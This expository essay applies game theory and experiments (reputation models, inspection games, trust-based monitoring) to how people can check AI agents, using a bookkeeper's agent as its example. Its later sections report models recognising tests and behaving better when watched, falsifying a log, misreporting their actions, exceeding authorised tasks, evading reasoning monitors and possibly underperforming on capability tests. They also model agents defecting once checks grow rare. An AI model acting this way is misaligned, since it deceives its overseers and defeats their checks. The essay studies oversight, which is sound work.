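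Someone who ignored all this and only counted successes would, after 928 cooperative rounds, put the chance of cooperation in the next round at 929/930. That forecast would be nearly right, as similar forecasts would have been for most of the game. But she would be wrong to assume that the machine will keep cooperating when few rounds remain. If it is strategic, it cooperated only to protect what it could gain in later rounds, and a count of successes doesn't show how many rounds are left.

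The 928 rounds of cooperation are still real gains. If a bookkeeper's agent behaves well only because its vendor wants next year's contract, she still gets her invoices matched this year. She should worry when the contract is about to lapse, or when the vendor could gain more from a single batch than from all its future business with her.

### Limits of the theorem

The figure of 72 is an upper limit on how long the imitation might fail to hold, and the true length is probably shorter. Kreps and colleagues illustrate this with the same a and b and a person who is certain that the machine plays tit-for-tat. Their bound allows for defection in the last ten rounds, but defection should occur only in the last one. They describe play in the closing rounds as very complex and do not solve for it.

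The theorem of Kreps and colleagues requires less doubt about the machine's type than it seems to. Suppose the person knows that the machine is strategic, but the machine isn't sure that she knows. The machine will still imitate tit-for-tat to try to deceive her, and she will act as if deceived because she gains from its cooperation too. The same can happen with further layers of uncertainty, such as when the machine knows that she knows, but she isn't sure of that. Cooperation lasts until near the end of the game as long as the machine's type is not common knowledge. An observer therefore could not infer from their behaviour that either one believed in the other's good character.

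The kind of doubt matters more than its size. A machine that can only play tit-for-tat bases each move on the person's previous one. Suppose instead that the person doubts only the machine's payoffs within a round, and thinks it may do better by returning cooperation than by exploiting it. If everyone knows that the person is tempted to defect, she will defect in the last round. A machine with those payoffs predicts this and defects too, since cooperating alone would earn it b. Backward induction then rules out cooperation in every earlier round. Kreps and colleagues find that cooperation can return if both sides have such doubts about each other, but it is only one of several equilibria, and each side will cooperate only if it expects the other to.

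The bookkeeper's case is easier because nobody supposes that she is tempted. She will rely on an agent she thinks is probably honest even on the last batch, so a reputation for honesty stays valuable to the end. Doubt about only the agent's payoffs can then be enough to sustain good behaviour. The first laboratory test of this idea used a game with the same structure.

In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) let the unlikely type follow a rule other than tit-for-tat. They proved that, by choosing the rule suitably, a theorist can approximate any outcome in which each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on him, even if the unlikely type's probability is arbitrarily small. Tit-for-tat leads to cooperation, but other rules can lead to different outcomes, so the prediction of cooperation depends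 on assuming that tit-for-tat is the exception people have in mind. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an equilibrium by how plausible the required irrationality is.

### Laboratory tests

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had subjects play a lending game eight times in a row. One player decided whether to lend, and if he did, the other repaid or reneged. Borrowers usually earned more by reneging, but with a small probability set by the experimenters, a borrower's payoffs made repaying the better choice. In the sequential equilibrium, borrowers who would rather renege still repay in the early periods, then renege increasingly often as the end approaches.

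After many repetitions of the eight-period game, subjects played roughly as the theory predicts, though borrowers repaid more often and until later in the game. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming that lenders arrived with a "homemade" prior, which added 0.17 to the probability that a borrower would prefer to repay.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, gave some reason to be suspicious of this after-the-fact adjustment. With the same payoffs as Camerer and Weigelt, they obtained much the same results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Homemade priors could not account for the shift, and the prior that Camerer and Weigelt had estimated did not fit the new data. People do seem to protect a reputation when they benefit from it, but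 the theory poorly predicts how they respond when the stakes change, which is what a vendor or a regulator would most like to know.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model directly. They varied whether subjects could build a reputation and what subjects believed about the chance that an opponent was irrational or altruistic. Subjects in ten-round games cooperated more than subjects in one-shot games, and more in the early rounds than in the late ones, as the model predicts. But subjects who could not build a reputation also kept cooperating, and their rate of cooperation had not declined even after 200 single-shot rounds.

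Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are simply altruistic, and that the reputations in the repeated games were well deserved. People's belief that an opponent is altruistic may even match the actual chance that he is. This makes the homemade prior look less ad hoc, but it does not settle whether cooperation declines as players gain experience. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, still found the earlier evidence on that question inconclusive. In their own analysis, the parameters of the game significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start, contrary to backward induction.

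If people have a fairly accurate q for one another, that is presumably because they have spent their lives among other people. The bookkeeper has no such experience with a newly released agent. She might use the q she has for human clerks, but these experiments give no reason to think it would be right.

### One record, many copies

A borrower in the laboratory makes his own record, but thousands of copies of the same software agent may contribute to one. *TIP* (2023), which models trust in teams of several people and several robots, draws on the reputation systems of online marketplaces, where a buyer can look up a seller she has never dealt with. The bookkeeper could look up her agent in the same way. If nine other clients have each checked one batch and found it sound, she has her nine successes immediately.

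She can add up the copies' results only if their batches resemble hers. The copies also share the same faults, so if a large supplier introduces a new form that the agent misreads, every copy will fail on it the same morning. A thousand clean records from the week before would have been no more useful than one for predicting that failure.

Sharing records also gives the vendor more reason to keep the agent honest. In the 1982 model, a machine that defects loses the cooperation of one person. If clients share records, the vendor could lose all of them over one failure that they trace to its cost-cutting. This incentive is good for the bookkeeper, but it makes the agent's clean record weaker evidence of how the vendor would treat a client who could not share records.

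In all these models a player's type stays fixed, but a developer can change a machine's type with an update. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A customer who assumed the new version would behave as well as its predecessor would have been wrong, although OpenAI's tests caught the change first.

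Other changes have reached users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a habit that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They also tracked how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in ordinary use. The typical rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, though the largest jumps came between models. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions at the time, so the causes are hard to separate.

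The bookkeeper can allow for updates in her count. Suppose she has seen 98 sound batches and no bad ones, so that her estimate is 0.99, and the vendor then releases a new version. Let c be the chance that this is in effect a different agent, about which she knows nothing and which she would rate at 0.5. Her estimate becomes

0.99(1 − c) + 0.5c,

which drops below 0.9 once c exceeds about 0.18. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the update changed the agent in ways that matter, she should go back to checking, whatever the old version did.

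### Models that recognise tests

In the 1982 model, every round counts and the person sees them all, so the machine must behave well when it matters to earn a good record. A machine with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real work, can earn a good record more easily by behaving well only in tests. Since 2025, researchers have found a good deal of this ability in large language models.

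Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought the problem to wide attention. It told safety researchers *‘I think you’re testing me’*, which became the headline of an article by Nolan (2025). Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* (2025) cites the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, which found that the model showed awareness of being tested about 13 per cent of the time, far more than earlier models, and generally behaved unusually well after noticing. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal representations that seemed to carry this awareness, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

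This is evidence that the test results made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. Even with its recognition of tests suppressed, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test made the model's ethical principles more prominent in its processing, and did not think the model wished to fool the evaluators. Even on that reading, the company could not rule out that the low rates of deception in its tests were partly due to the model's awareness that it was being tested.

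Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for the origin of such reasoning in OpenAI's o3 by examining a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. During this training, the share of alignment tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it included no tasks of that kind. They use "metagaming" for the broader habit of reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or oversee the work.

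One of their tests, which gives the model an incentive to falsify a log, shows how pooling can arise from training. At the end of the capabilities training, the model took the misaligned action in 95.2 per cent of runs, and its reasoning showed metagaming in 54.9 per cent. In the version that OpenAI released, the figures were 0.7 and 2.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the later training may have taught the model either to act well for the right reasons or to stop writing down its metagaming. Either change would produce the same record, and the two researchers were still working on a way to tell which had occurred.

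If good behaviour depended mainly on the model's beliefs about monitoring, it would appear in real use only where the model believed that someone was watching. For example, a model working with sensitive data might conclude that nobody was likely to log its actions. Similarly, a bookkeeper who had checked nine batches of an agent's work would have poor evidence about the tenth if the agent could tell that she had stopped checking.

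Tests are easy to tell from real use. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or real use. The copies classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of runs from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Most of the judgements seemed to rest on crude cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

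Suppose an agent recognises 99 per cent of tests. It skips no delivery notes when it recognises a test, and one in a hundred when it takes the work to be real. The chance that it skips even one note in a test of 1,000 is under 10 per cent, but it will skip about ten in 1,000 notes of real work.

No one has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves like this agent. Being able to spot tests when asked is different from doing so unprompted. In tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developers did not intend, the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.018 per cent in real traffic. Williams and colleagues report that graders more often judged this awareness to affect the model's decisions in alignment tests than in realistic conversations.

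Later models have better records but are also more aware of being tested, which makes the records harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that placed a tempting shortcut beside very hard hacking problems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use. The news outlet Forkast reported in September 2026 that the outside evaluator Apollo Research had found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

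OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, expects that without a change of course, future versions will always recognise when they are being tested. He also suspects, based on uneven scores, that the model detected some tests of dangerous biological capabilities and did worse on them as a result, though he leaves open whether it did so deliberately. An evaluator who has only the scores can't tell whether alignment held steady or the model got better at recognising tests.

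One response is to make tests that a model cannot tell from real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model rewrite the last reply without seeing the original. GPT-5.2 classed only 5.12 per cent of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. The simulations also predicted later behaviour fairly well. Where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, they predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which concerned the calculator habit, was off by a factor of 21.

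An agent that opens files and sends messages is harder to simulate than a chat, because the simulation must also produce the responses to its actions. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate those responses. At first, when another model compared simulated runs with real ones, it picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, when the imitating model could consult the original run, the matching files, past responses from the same tools and read-only network services.

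The bookkeeper can do something similar without this machinery. She can put last quarter's invoices, whose correct matches she already knows, unmarked into the agent's ordinary queue. This will reveal mistakes common enough to turn up in a few thousand invoices. She will miss rare ones, as much larger samples do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

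## How often a supervisor must check

A clean record is weak evidence that an agent is honest if the agent can tell when the bookkeeper is checking. But if it can't tell which batches she will check, checking a few may be enough to keep it honest on all of them. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field back to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s.

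*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket inspectors in Munich to illustrate the problem. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. A single inspector would collect plenty of fines, because many passengers would ride without paying, but the transport network would lose their fares. If the network checked everyone, everyone would pay, but it would need a large, expensive staff that collected no fines.

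The bookkeeper is in a similar position if her vendor saves money whenever the agent skips delivery notes. If she checks every batch, the vendor does best to have the agent open the notes. She then finds nothing wrong and would rather stop checking. If she never checks, the vendor does best to let the agent skip the notes, and she would rather start checking. Whatever fixed choices the two sides make, one of them will want to change.

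### The smallest rate that deters

She can instead check at random. Let s be what the machine, or whoever configures it, saves by deviating unseen, and let F be what it loses if she catches it, both compared with behaving well. If she checks a share c of the batches, deviating gains s with probability 1 − c and loses F with probability c. It does not pay on average when

cF ≥ (1 − c)s,

which rearranges to

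c ≥ s/(s + F).

Suppose skipping the notes saves the vendor $5 a batch, and the vendor loses $95 in later business if she finds out. The smallest deterrent rate is then 5/(5 + 95), or 5 per cent. The vendor is indifferent at that rate, so she should check slightly more often. In Munich, a fare dodger saves the fare if no inspector comes and pays the fine instead of the fare if one does. The formula then reduces to the fare divided by the fine, which is Avenhaus's result.

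This looks like the break-even probability, L/(L + G), but it uses the machine's gains and losses instead of the supervisor's. The $400 that a bad batch costs the bookkeeper's firm therefore doesn't affect how often she must check to prevent one, only whether preventing it is worth the expense.

Checks can also miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) represents the probability that an inspection catches a violation as λ. The bookkeeper must then check often enough that cλ, rather than c, reaches s/(s + F). Suppose an agent that skips notes gets 40 of its 400 matches wrong. A random sample of 20 matches will include at least one error about 88 per cent of the time, so she would have to check samples from 5.7 per cent of batches instead of checking 5 per cent in full. A full check costs $40 and a sample of 20 costs $2, so her average cost falls from $2 a batch to about 11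 cents.

Checks that take little effort work less well if honest agents also fail them. An agent that opens every note will still misread some. If the vendor loses her business after one wrong match, whatever the cause, she gains less by being honest. In Avenhaus's model of treaty verification, an inspector must catch a larger share of violations as false alarms become more frequent or more harmful to the inspected party.

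### Committing to a rate

If the bookkeeper doesn't disclose her checking rate, the only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomises at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. She leaves the vendor indifferent by checking 5 per cent of batches in full. A check costs her $40 and prevents a $400 loss if the batch is bad, so she is indifferent when the agent skips notes on one batch in ten. Checking and not checking then cost her the same on average, $40 a batch, which is what she would spend if she checked everything.

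The bookkeeper does much better if she can commit to her inspection rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), building on earlier work by Maschler, shows that an inspector who commits should choose the same rate as in the mixed equilibrium, but that the inspected party then always complies. At exactly this rate, the inspected party does equally well by complying or violating, but the inspector could always break the tie by inspecting slightly more. Committing cuts the bookkeeper's cost from $40 a batch to just over $2, and the vendor does no worse than before.

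Keeping the commitment may be hard, because every check will find sound work and seem to waste $40. The Munich treasurer's complaint has the same weakness, since inspectors who deterred every fare dodger would collect no fines. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that decides whether to inspect, with a probability others can verify. The bookkeeper could let a program pick batches at random and show the vendor how it works.

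### A robot that does not know its supervisor

Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2019), in *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior*, apply this reasoning to a person who supervises a robot and is responsible for what it does. They say the supervisor trusts the robot when she chooses not to observe it. In their game the supervisor's type is also hidden, because the robot knows the range of safety requirements supervisors have but not which supervisor it is working for.

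The robot can make a safe plan that every possible supervisor would accept, or a risky plan that takes less effort but that only a fraction r of them would accept. It prefers the risky plan if it can carry it out without being stopped, not out of malice but because it may have other goals or other supervisors to serve. The supervisor can inspect the plan before the robot starts, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither. If she sees a plan she considers unsafe, she stops it, and the robot is penalized for not reaching the goal. If she doesn't look and the robot breaks one of her requirements, she suffers the largest loss in the game.

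In the worked example, a robot has to bring an employee coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from reception. The safe plan is to deliver them separately, which means extra trips along a long corridor. The risky plan is to carry both on one tray, where the coffee might spill on the parcel. One of the two possible supervisors objects to the tray, so r is 0.5. The table gives the costs under this stricter supervisor, with the robot's cost first in each cell.

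| | She inspects the plan | She watches execution | She does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky plan** | 23.54, 1.835 | 26.54, 9.5 | 13.54, 20 |
| **Safe plan** | 17.80, 0.95 | 17.80, 8 | 17.80, 0 |

The robot's 13.54 consists of 3.54 for making the risky plan and 10 for carrying it out. The safe plan takes 3.80 to make and 14 to carry out, for a total of 17.80. If the supervisor inspects the risky plan and rejects it, the robot avoids the 10 but incurs a penalty of 20. If she stops the robot partway through, it incurs the same penalty plus 3 for the part it has done.

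With the strict supervisor, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If she doesn't check at all, the robot takes the risky plan. She would then rather inspect the plan, so the robot switches to the safe one, and then she would rather not check. With the lenient supervisor, who accepts both plans, the pair in which the robot uses the tray and she doesn't check is stable.

Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the game has no stable pair of fixed choices when some possible supervisors would reject the risky plan. But they prove this by considering the strict supervisor separately, and the robot doesn't know which supervisor it has. If more than 57.4 per cent of supervisors would accept the tray, the robot does best to propose it even if all the strict ones inspect. There is then a stable outcome in which the robot always proposes the tray and strict supervisors always inspect and reject the plan.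 Below that share, the strict supervisor and the robot keep changing their choices in response to each other, as before.

### The trust boundary

The game with the strict supervisor has a mixed equilibrium. She is indifferent between inspecting the plan and not checking at all if the robot chooses the risky plan about 5 per cent of the time. Zahedi and colleagues reject this solution because a robot that sometimes chooses an unsafe plan can't guarantee safety. They look instead for ways of dividing the supervisor's attention that make the safe plan the better option for the robot, so that it chooses that plan every time. They call the line between these divisions and the rest the trust boundary.

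Let q<sub>N</sub> be the probability that she does neither and q<sub>E</sub> the probability that she watches execution. She inspects the plan the rest of the time. The robot prefers the safe plan when

23.54(1 − q<sub>E</sub> − q<sub>N</sub>) + 26.54q<sub>E</sub> + 13.54q<sub>N</sub> > 17.80,

which simplifies to 10q<sub>N</sub> − 3q<sub>E</sub> < 5.74. The trust boundary is therefore

10q<sub>N</sub> − 3q<sub>E</sub> = 5.74.

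If the supervisor never watches execution, q<sub>N</sub> can be as high as 0.574, so she needs to inspect the plan only 42.6 per cent of the time. The robot saves 4.26 by taking the risky plan unseen and loses 5.74 if she rejects it, so the formula for the deterrent rate also gives 4.26/(4.26 + 5.74) = 0.426.

If she only watches execution, the robot loses 8.74 when she stops it, and the rate at which she must check falls to 4.26/13, or about 32.8 per cent. She loses 8 each time she watches the safe plan and only 0.95 each time she inspects it. Her average loss is 2.62 if she watches at the lower rate and 0.40 if she inspects at the higher one. Mixtures along the boundary fall in between, so she should inspect plans and not watch execution.

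The trust boundary is in effect von Stengel's commitment solution applied to a robot. It works only if the robot knows the supervisor's inspection rate and expects her to keep to it. Once the robot is certain to choose the safe plan, she would save 0.95 by skipping any one inspection, just as the bookkeeper would save $40.

Zahedi and colleagues calculate the boundary as if the robot knew that it had the strict supervisor. If it thinks there is an even chance that its supervisor would accept the tray, it expects only half the penalty, and the strict supervisor has to inspect 85.2 per cent of plans. In general, the rate becomes

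s/[(1 − r)(s + F)].

The paper uses a Bayesian game because the robot is uncertain, and in this example that uncertainty doubles the amount of checking. A strict supervisor could halve that amount by telling the robot that she objects to the tray, provided the robot believed her.

### Whether people find the right rate

Zahedi and colleagues tested whether people find the best rate by themselves. They asked 32 engineering graduate students to imagine supervising a robot for an hour in which they could also earn money by grading exam papers. The study combined inspecting plans and watching execution into one action, monitoring. Participants saw the payoffs and chose how to divide the hour between monitoring and grading. They did this five times, learning their result after each trial.

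The best choice was to monitor for 32.7 per cent of the hour, or 19.6 minutes. In the first trial, 18 participants monitored for longer than necessary and gave up money they could have earned by grading. Nine monitored too little and ended up worse off because the robot took the risky plan and failed. Only five came close to the optimum.

Participants' later choices were less extreme, and in the last two trials few monitored for less than a quarter of the hour or more than three quarters. An early version of the preprint, *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019), says these later choices clustered around the optimum. The 2022 revision is more cautious, reporting that choices in the final trial still differed significantly from the optimum (p = 0.0052) and concluding that people at best learned to avoid certain strategies.

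The revision also adds a second study, in which 26 students supervised a simulated robot for seven rounds and could leave at any step to label images for points. Half were told that ten steps of monitoring, out of 29, would keep the robot safe. On average, this advised group monitored closer to the optimum than the unadvised group (p = 0.0145). In the last round, only the unadvised group still differed significantly from the optimum, although with 13 people in each group a modest difference could easily go undetected.

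A participant who was unsure of the exact threshold would have been sensible to monitor for a few steps more than the optimum. In the second study, each extra step lost a participant about 7 points of labelling, while monitoring too little lost 200. The studies tested only people, since the experimenters had programmed the simulated robot to behave well when monitoring was above the threshold. They show that people can use the advice, but not that a real machine would respond to it.

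The work appeared in a journal as *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2025). Its subtitle refers to "guiding" the supervisor's observation strategy, whereas the preprint's title referred to inferring it. "Guiding" suits the second study better, because that study tested whether people follow a recommended rate. The costs and results described above come from the preprint.

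### When checking does not deter

The deterrent rate is only as accurate as the estimate of the robot's penalty, F, which Zahedi and colleagues set at 20, twice the cost of carrying out the risky plan. The penalty has to be large because a robot whose plan is rejected does not have to execute it. With a penalty of 16, the strict supervisor would have to inspect 71 per cent of plans to deter the robot, and with a penalty below 14.26, even inspecting every plan would not deter it.

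A planning program responds to such a penalty only if a developer includes it in the objective that the program optimises. The bookkeeper's agent may have no such objective, in which case her checks deter only the vendor, and only from choices the vendor controls. If the agent skips notes because of a training quirk unknown to the vendor, or can't read some of the scans, a 5 per cent checking rate will leave about 95 per cent of the bad batches undetected. The bookkeeper would then need to estimate the chance of sound work again and compare it with 0.9.

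The machine must also be unable to tell when someone is watching. Avenhaus reports that Munich's inspection rate was roughly what the formula recommends, but suggests that the inspectors lost money partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised them. If the bookkeeper's agent recognises half of her checks in advance and behaves well on those, she has to raise her rate from 5 to about 9.5 per cent, because a check is less likely than her overall rate implies when the agent notices nothing. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, as some language models can with standard tests, she has to check 84 per cent of batches.

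A machine may be able to work out when it is safe to deviate even if every check is a surprise. Von Stengel considers an inspector with a limited number of inspections, which the other side can count. If the bookkeeper has one full check for the next ten batches, and the vendor knows this, she should use it on the first batch with probability 1/29. The agent behaves until she has used the check, then skips notes in every remaining batch. She would do better to decide at random, independently for each batch, whether to check it, so that the vendor can't use past checks to predict later ones.

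The participants in the second study were even easier to predict, because they watched from the start of a round and then left. This was harmless only because Zahedi and colleagues assume that a robot can't change plans once it has started. They also assume that it doesn't lie about its plan. Without these assumptions, a robot could show the supervisor the safe plan and then put everything on one tray, so inspecting plans would not deter it. She would have to watch execution about a third of the time, at more than six times the cost. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* gives a reason not to assume honesty without evidence, since its robots exploit people's tendency to take their actions at face value.

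Zahedi and colleagues also warn that over repeated tasks, a robot could behave safely until its supervisor stopped checking, then exploit her trust when the stakes were high. This would be possible only if she checked less often as her trust grew. In *Modeling the Interplay between Human Trust and Monitoring*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) used data from an online study to build models that use a supervisor's trust in a robot to predict how likely she is to monitor it.

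## Trust as checking less over repeated interactions

A supervisor who checks less as her trust grows saves time on every later job, but she also gives a machine that values future payoffs a reason to cooperate until checks are rare and then defect. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) modelled this trade-off in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Perret and colleagues later extended the model to the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt. Both papers measure trust by how rarely one party checks the other.

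### Separating trust from cooperation

Suppose two bookkeepers each pay 50 batches of invoices based on their agents' results. The first audits every batch after paying. The second audits the first three and then about one in four. Both have cooperated all 50 times, so anyone who measures trust by cooperation must conclude that they trust their agents equally, even though the second audits far less often.

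Counting audits avoids the confusion between cause and outcome that Perret and colleagues object to. A researcher can find cooperation without trust, as with the first bookkeeper, and then compare groups that reduce their checking with groups that don't.

A low checking rate does not by itself show trust, because someone who has decided to cheat her partner whatever he does also has no reason to check him. The measure therefore counts a fall in checking only when it follows good behaviour by the partner and the person checking less keeps cooperating.

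### Five strategies

In the model, two players play many rounds together, 50 on average in the main example. A player incurs a monitoring cost, ε, each time she checks what her partner did in a round. Most models of repeated games have no such cost. For the bookkeeper, it is the time an audit takes after she has paid a batch. The audit can't undo the payment, so it affects only what she does next.

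The players use five strategies:

- **Always cooperate** never checks.
- **Always defect** never checks either.
- **Tit-for-tat** pays the monitoring cost in every round, because it has to know the partner's last action to copy it.
- **Trust-based cooperation** plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative actions outnumber its defections by a set number, the trust threshold θ. From then on it cooperates and checks each round only with probability p, the later checking rate. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.
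- **Trust-based defection** behaves in the same way until it reaches the threshold, then defects in every remaining round.

Let mutual cooperation earn each player 1 a round, with a monitoring cost of 0.25, a trust threshold of 3 and a later checking rate of 0.25. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, but each pays for a check every round, so each earns 0.75. Two trust-based cooperators check for three rounds and then for about a quarter of the other 47, which makes 14.75 checks on average. Each earns

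1 − (14.75 × 0.25)/50 ≈ 0.93.

The other payoffs depend on the game. Han and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator earns 2, cooperating with a defector earns −1 and mutual defection earns 0. Their formulas give the following average payoffs per round for the strategy named first in each row.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Trust-based cooperation | Trust-based defection |
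|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.88 |
| **Always defect** | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 0.75 | −0.27 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| **Trust-based cooperation** | 0.93 | −0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| **Trust-based defection** | 1.93 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Always cooperating earns the most among other cooperators, but it has no defence against defectors. Trust-based cooperation and tit-for-tat lose to a constant defector only once. After that they defect too, but checking continues to lower their payoffs, so they end up at −0.27. A lone cooperator of either kind therefore does worse than the defectors around it. In a population that otherwise always defects, trust-based cooperation does better than defection once about 23 per cent of players use it, and tit-for-tat does so at about 28 per cent.

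### What a defector gains by waiting

The trust threshold gives no protection against a trust-based defector, which cooperates for the first three rounds just as an honest partner would. Its record therefore doesn't reveal its type, as with the strategic machine in the 1982 reputation theorem. A higher threshold would delay the betrayal without making it easier to predict, but the later checks limit the damage.

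A trust-based cooperator always loses the first round after the threshold. Each further round of exploitation requires that the previous check did not happen, which has probability 1 − p. Over the remaining 47 rounds, the defector can expect to exploit its partner

[1 − (1 − p)<sup>47</sup>]/p

times. At a later checking rate of 0.25 this comes to 4 rounds. At 0.04 it comes to about 21.

Waiting to defect earns less than being a trust-based cooperator at either checking rate. At a rate of 0.25, the defector earns 0.20 a round against a trust-based cooperator, compared with the 0.93 it could have earned by being a trust-based cooperator itself. At 0.04, it earns 0.90 instead of 0.98. Defection becomes the better choice only when the later checking rate falls below about 0.035. This threshold is a deterrent rate like the one in the inspection game, except that the penalty is the loss of future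 cooperation.

The penalty shrinks as the end of the game approaches. With six or fewer rounds left, even a checking rate of 0.25 no longer deters defection, because about four rounds of exploitation are worth more than the remaining cooperation. The model's defector doesn't take advantage of this, since it defects as soon as it has its partner's trust. A vendor that knows when the bookkeeper's contract ends could wait until near the end to defect.

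### Which strategies spread

Both papers use evolutionary game theory to work out which strategies would become common if players copied whatever worked for others, without assuming that anyone calculates the best strategy.

Imagine 100 players who play the repeated game with one another. Every so often, one player compares her average payoff with that of another player picked at random. She copies his strategy with probability

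1/(1 + e<sup>−β × lead</sup>),

where "lead" is how much more he earns than she does and β says how strongly players respond to it. Both papers set β at 0.1, so a lead of one full point a round raises the chance of copying only from 50 to 52.5 per cent. Success spreads slowly and luck matters a good deal.

Very rarely, a player tries a strategy that nobody else is using. The new strategy either dies out or takes over the population before anyone tries another, so everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time. The method calculates the chance of each possible takeover and, from these chances, the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. The papers call this share the strategy's frequency.

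In a population of 100, a single newcomer with no advantage has a 1 per cent chance of taking over. With the payoffs above, a trust-based cooperator among tit-for-tat players has a 2.1 per cent chance, while a tit-for-tat player among trust-based cooperators has a 0.4 per cent chance. The benefit of checking less often makes the first change nearly six times as likely as the second.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Han and colleagues found that trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy for checking costs up to about 0.3. Tit-for-tat did about as well when checking was free, but quickly became rare as the cost rose. At high costs the population mostly defected, but it still cooperated more when the two trust-based strategies were available.

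Han and colleagues also varied the stakes by multiplying all four payoffs while keeping the monitoring cost fixed. In games of 20 rounds, constant defection was most common at a tenth of the original stakes, because the monitoring cost was too high relative to the gains from cooperation. At 1,000 times the original stakes, trust-based defection was by far the most common, because a short game left too little time to make up for a betrayal. In longer games, trust-based cooperation stayed most common even at high stakes. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeper could reasonably check routine invoices from regular suppliers less, while still fully checking a single large payment to a new supplier.

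An intermediate rate of later checking worked best. Players who checked often wasted money, and players who almost never checked gave trust-based defectors too many rounds to exploit. When checking was cheap but trusting players rarely did it, adding the trust-based strategies reduced cooperation, because tit-for-tat had been careful enough to keep defectors out and the trusting players let them in.

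### Where trust helps less

Perret and colleagues ran the same analysis for all three games. The table compares their results at a monitoring cost of 0.25. "Mistakes" are rounds in which a player accidentally does the opposite of what its strategy requires.

| | Common cooperative strategies | Effect of trust-based strategies on cooperation, no mistakes | The same, with some mistakes | Effect of lowering the later checking rate from 0.25 to 0.04 |
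|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Trust-based cooperation | Increase | Increase | Less cooperation |
| **Snowdrift** | Trust-based and always cooperate | Small | Increase | More cooperation |
| **Stag Hunt** | Trust-based and always cooperate | Little or none | Increase | More cooperation |

Trust-based cooperation was common in all three games, but it changed the level of cooperation most where the temptation to defect was high. In a Stag Hunt, a player whose partner will cooperate has no reason to defect. Players who check help cooperation get started, but players who always cooperate can then take over and avoid the effort of checking. So if the bookkeeper's vendor gains nothing from careless work, cheaper audits may affect cooperation less than they would if the vendor were tempted.

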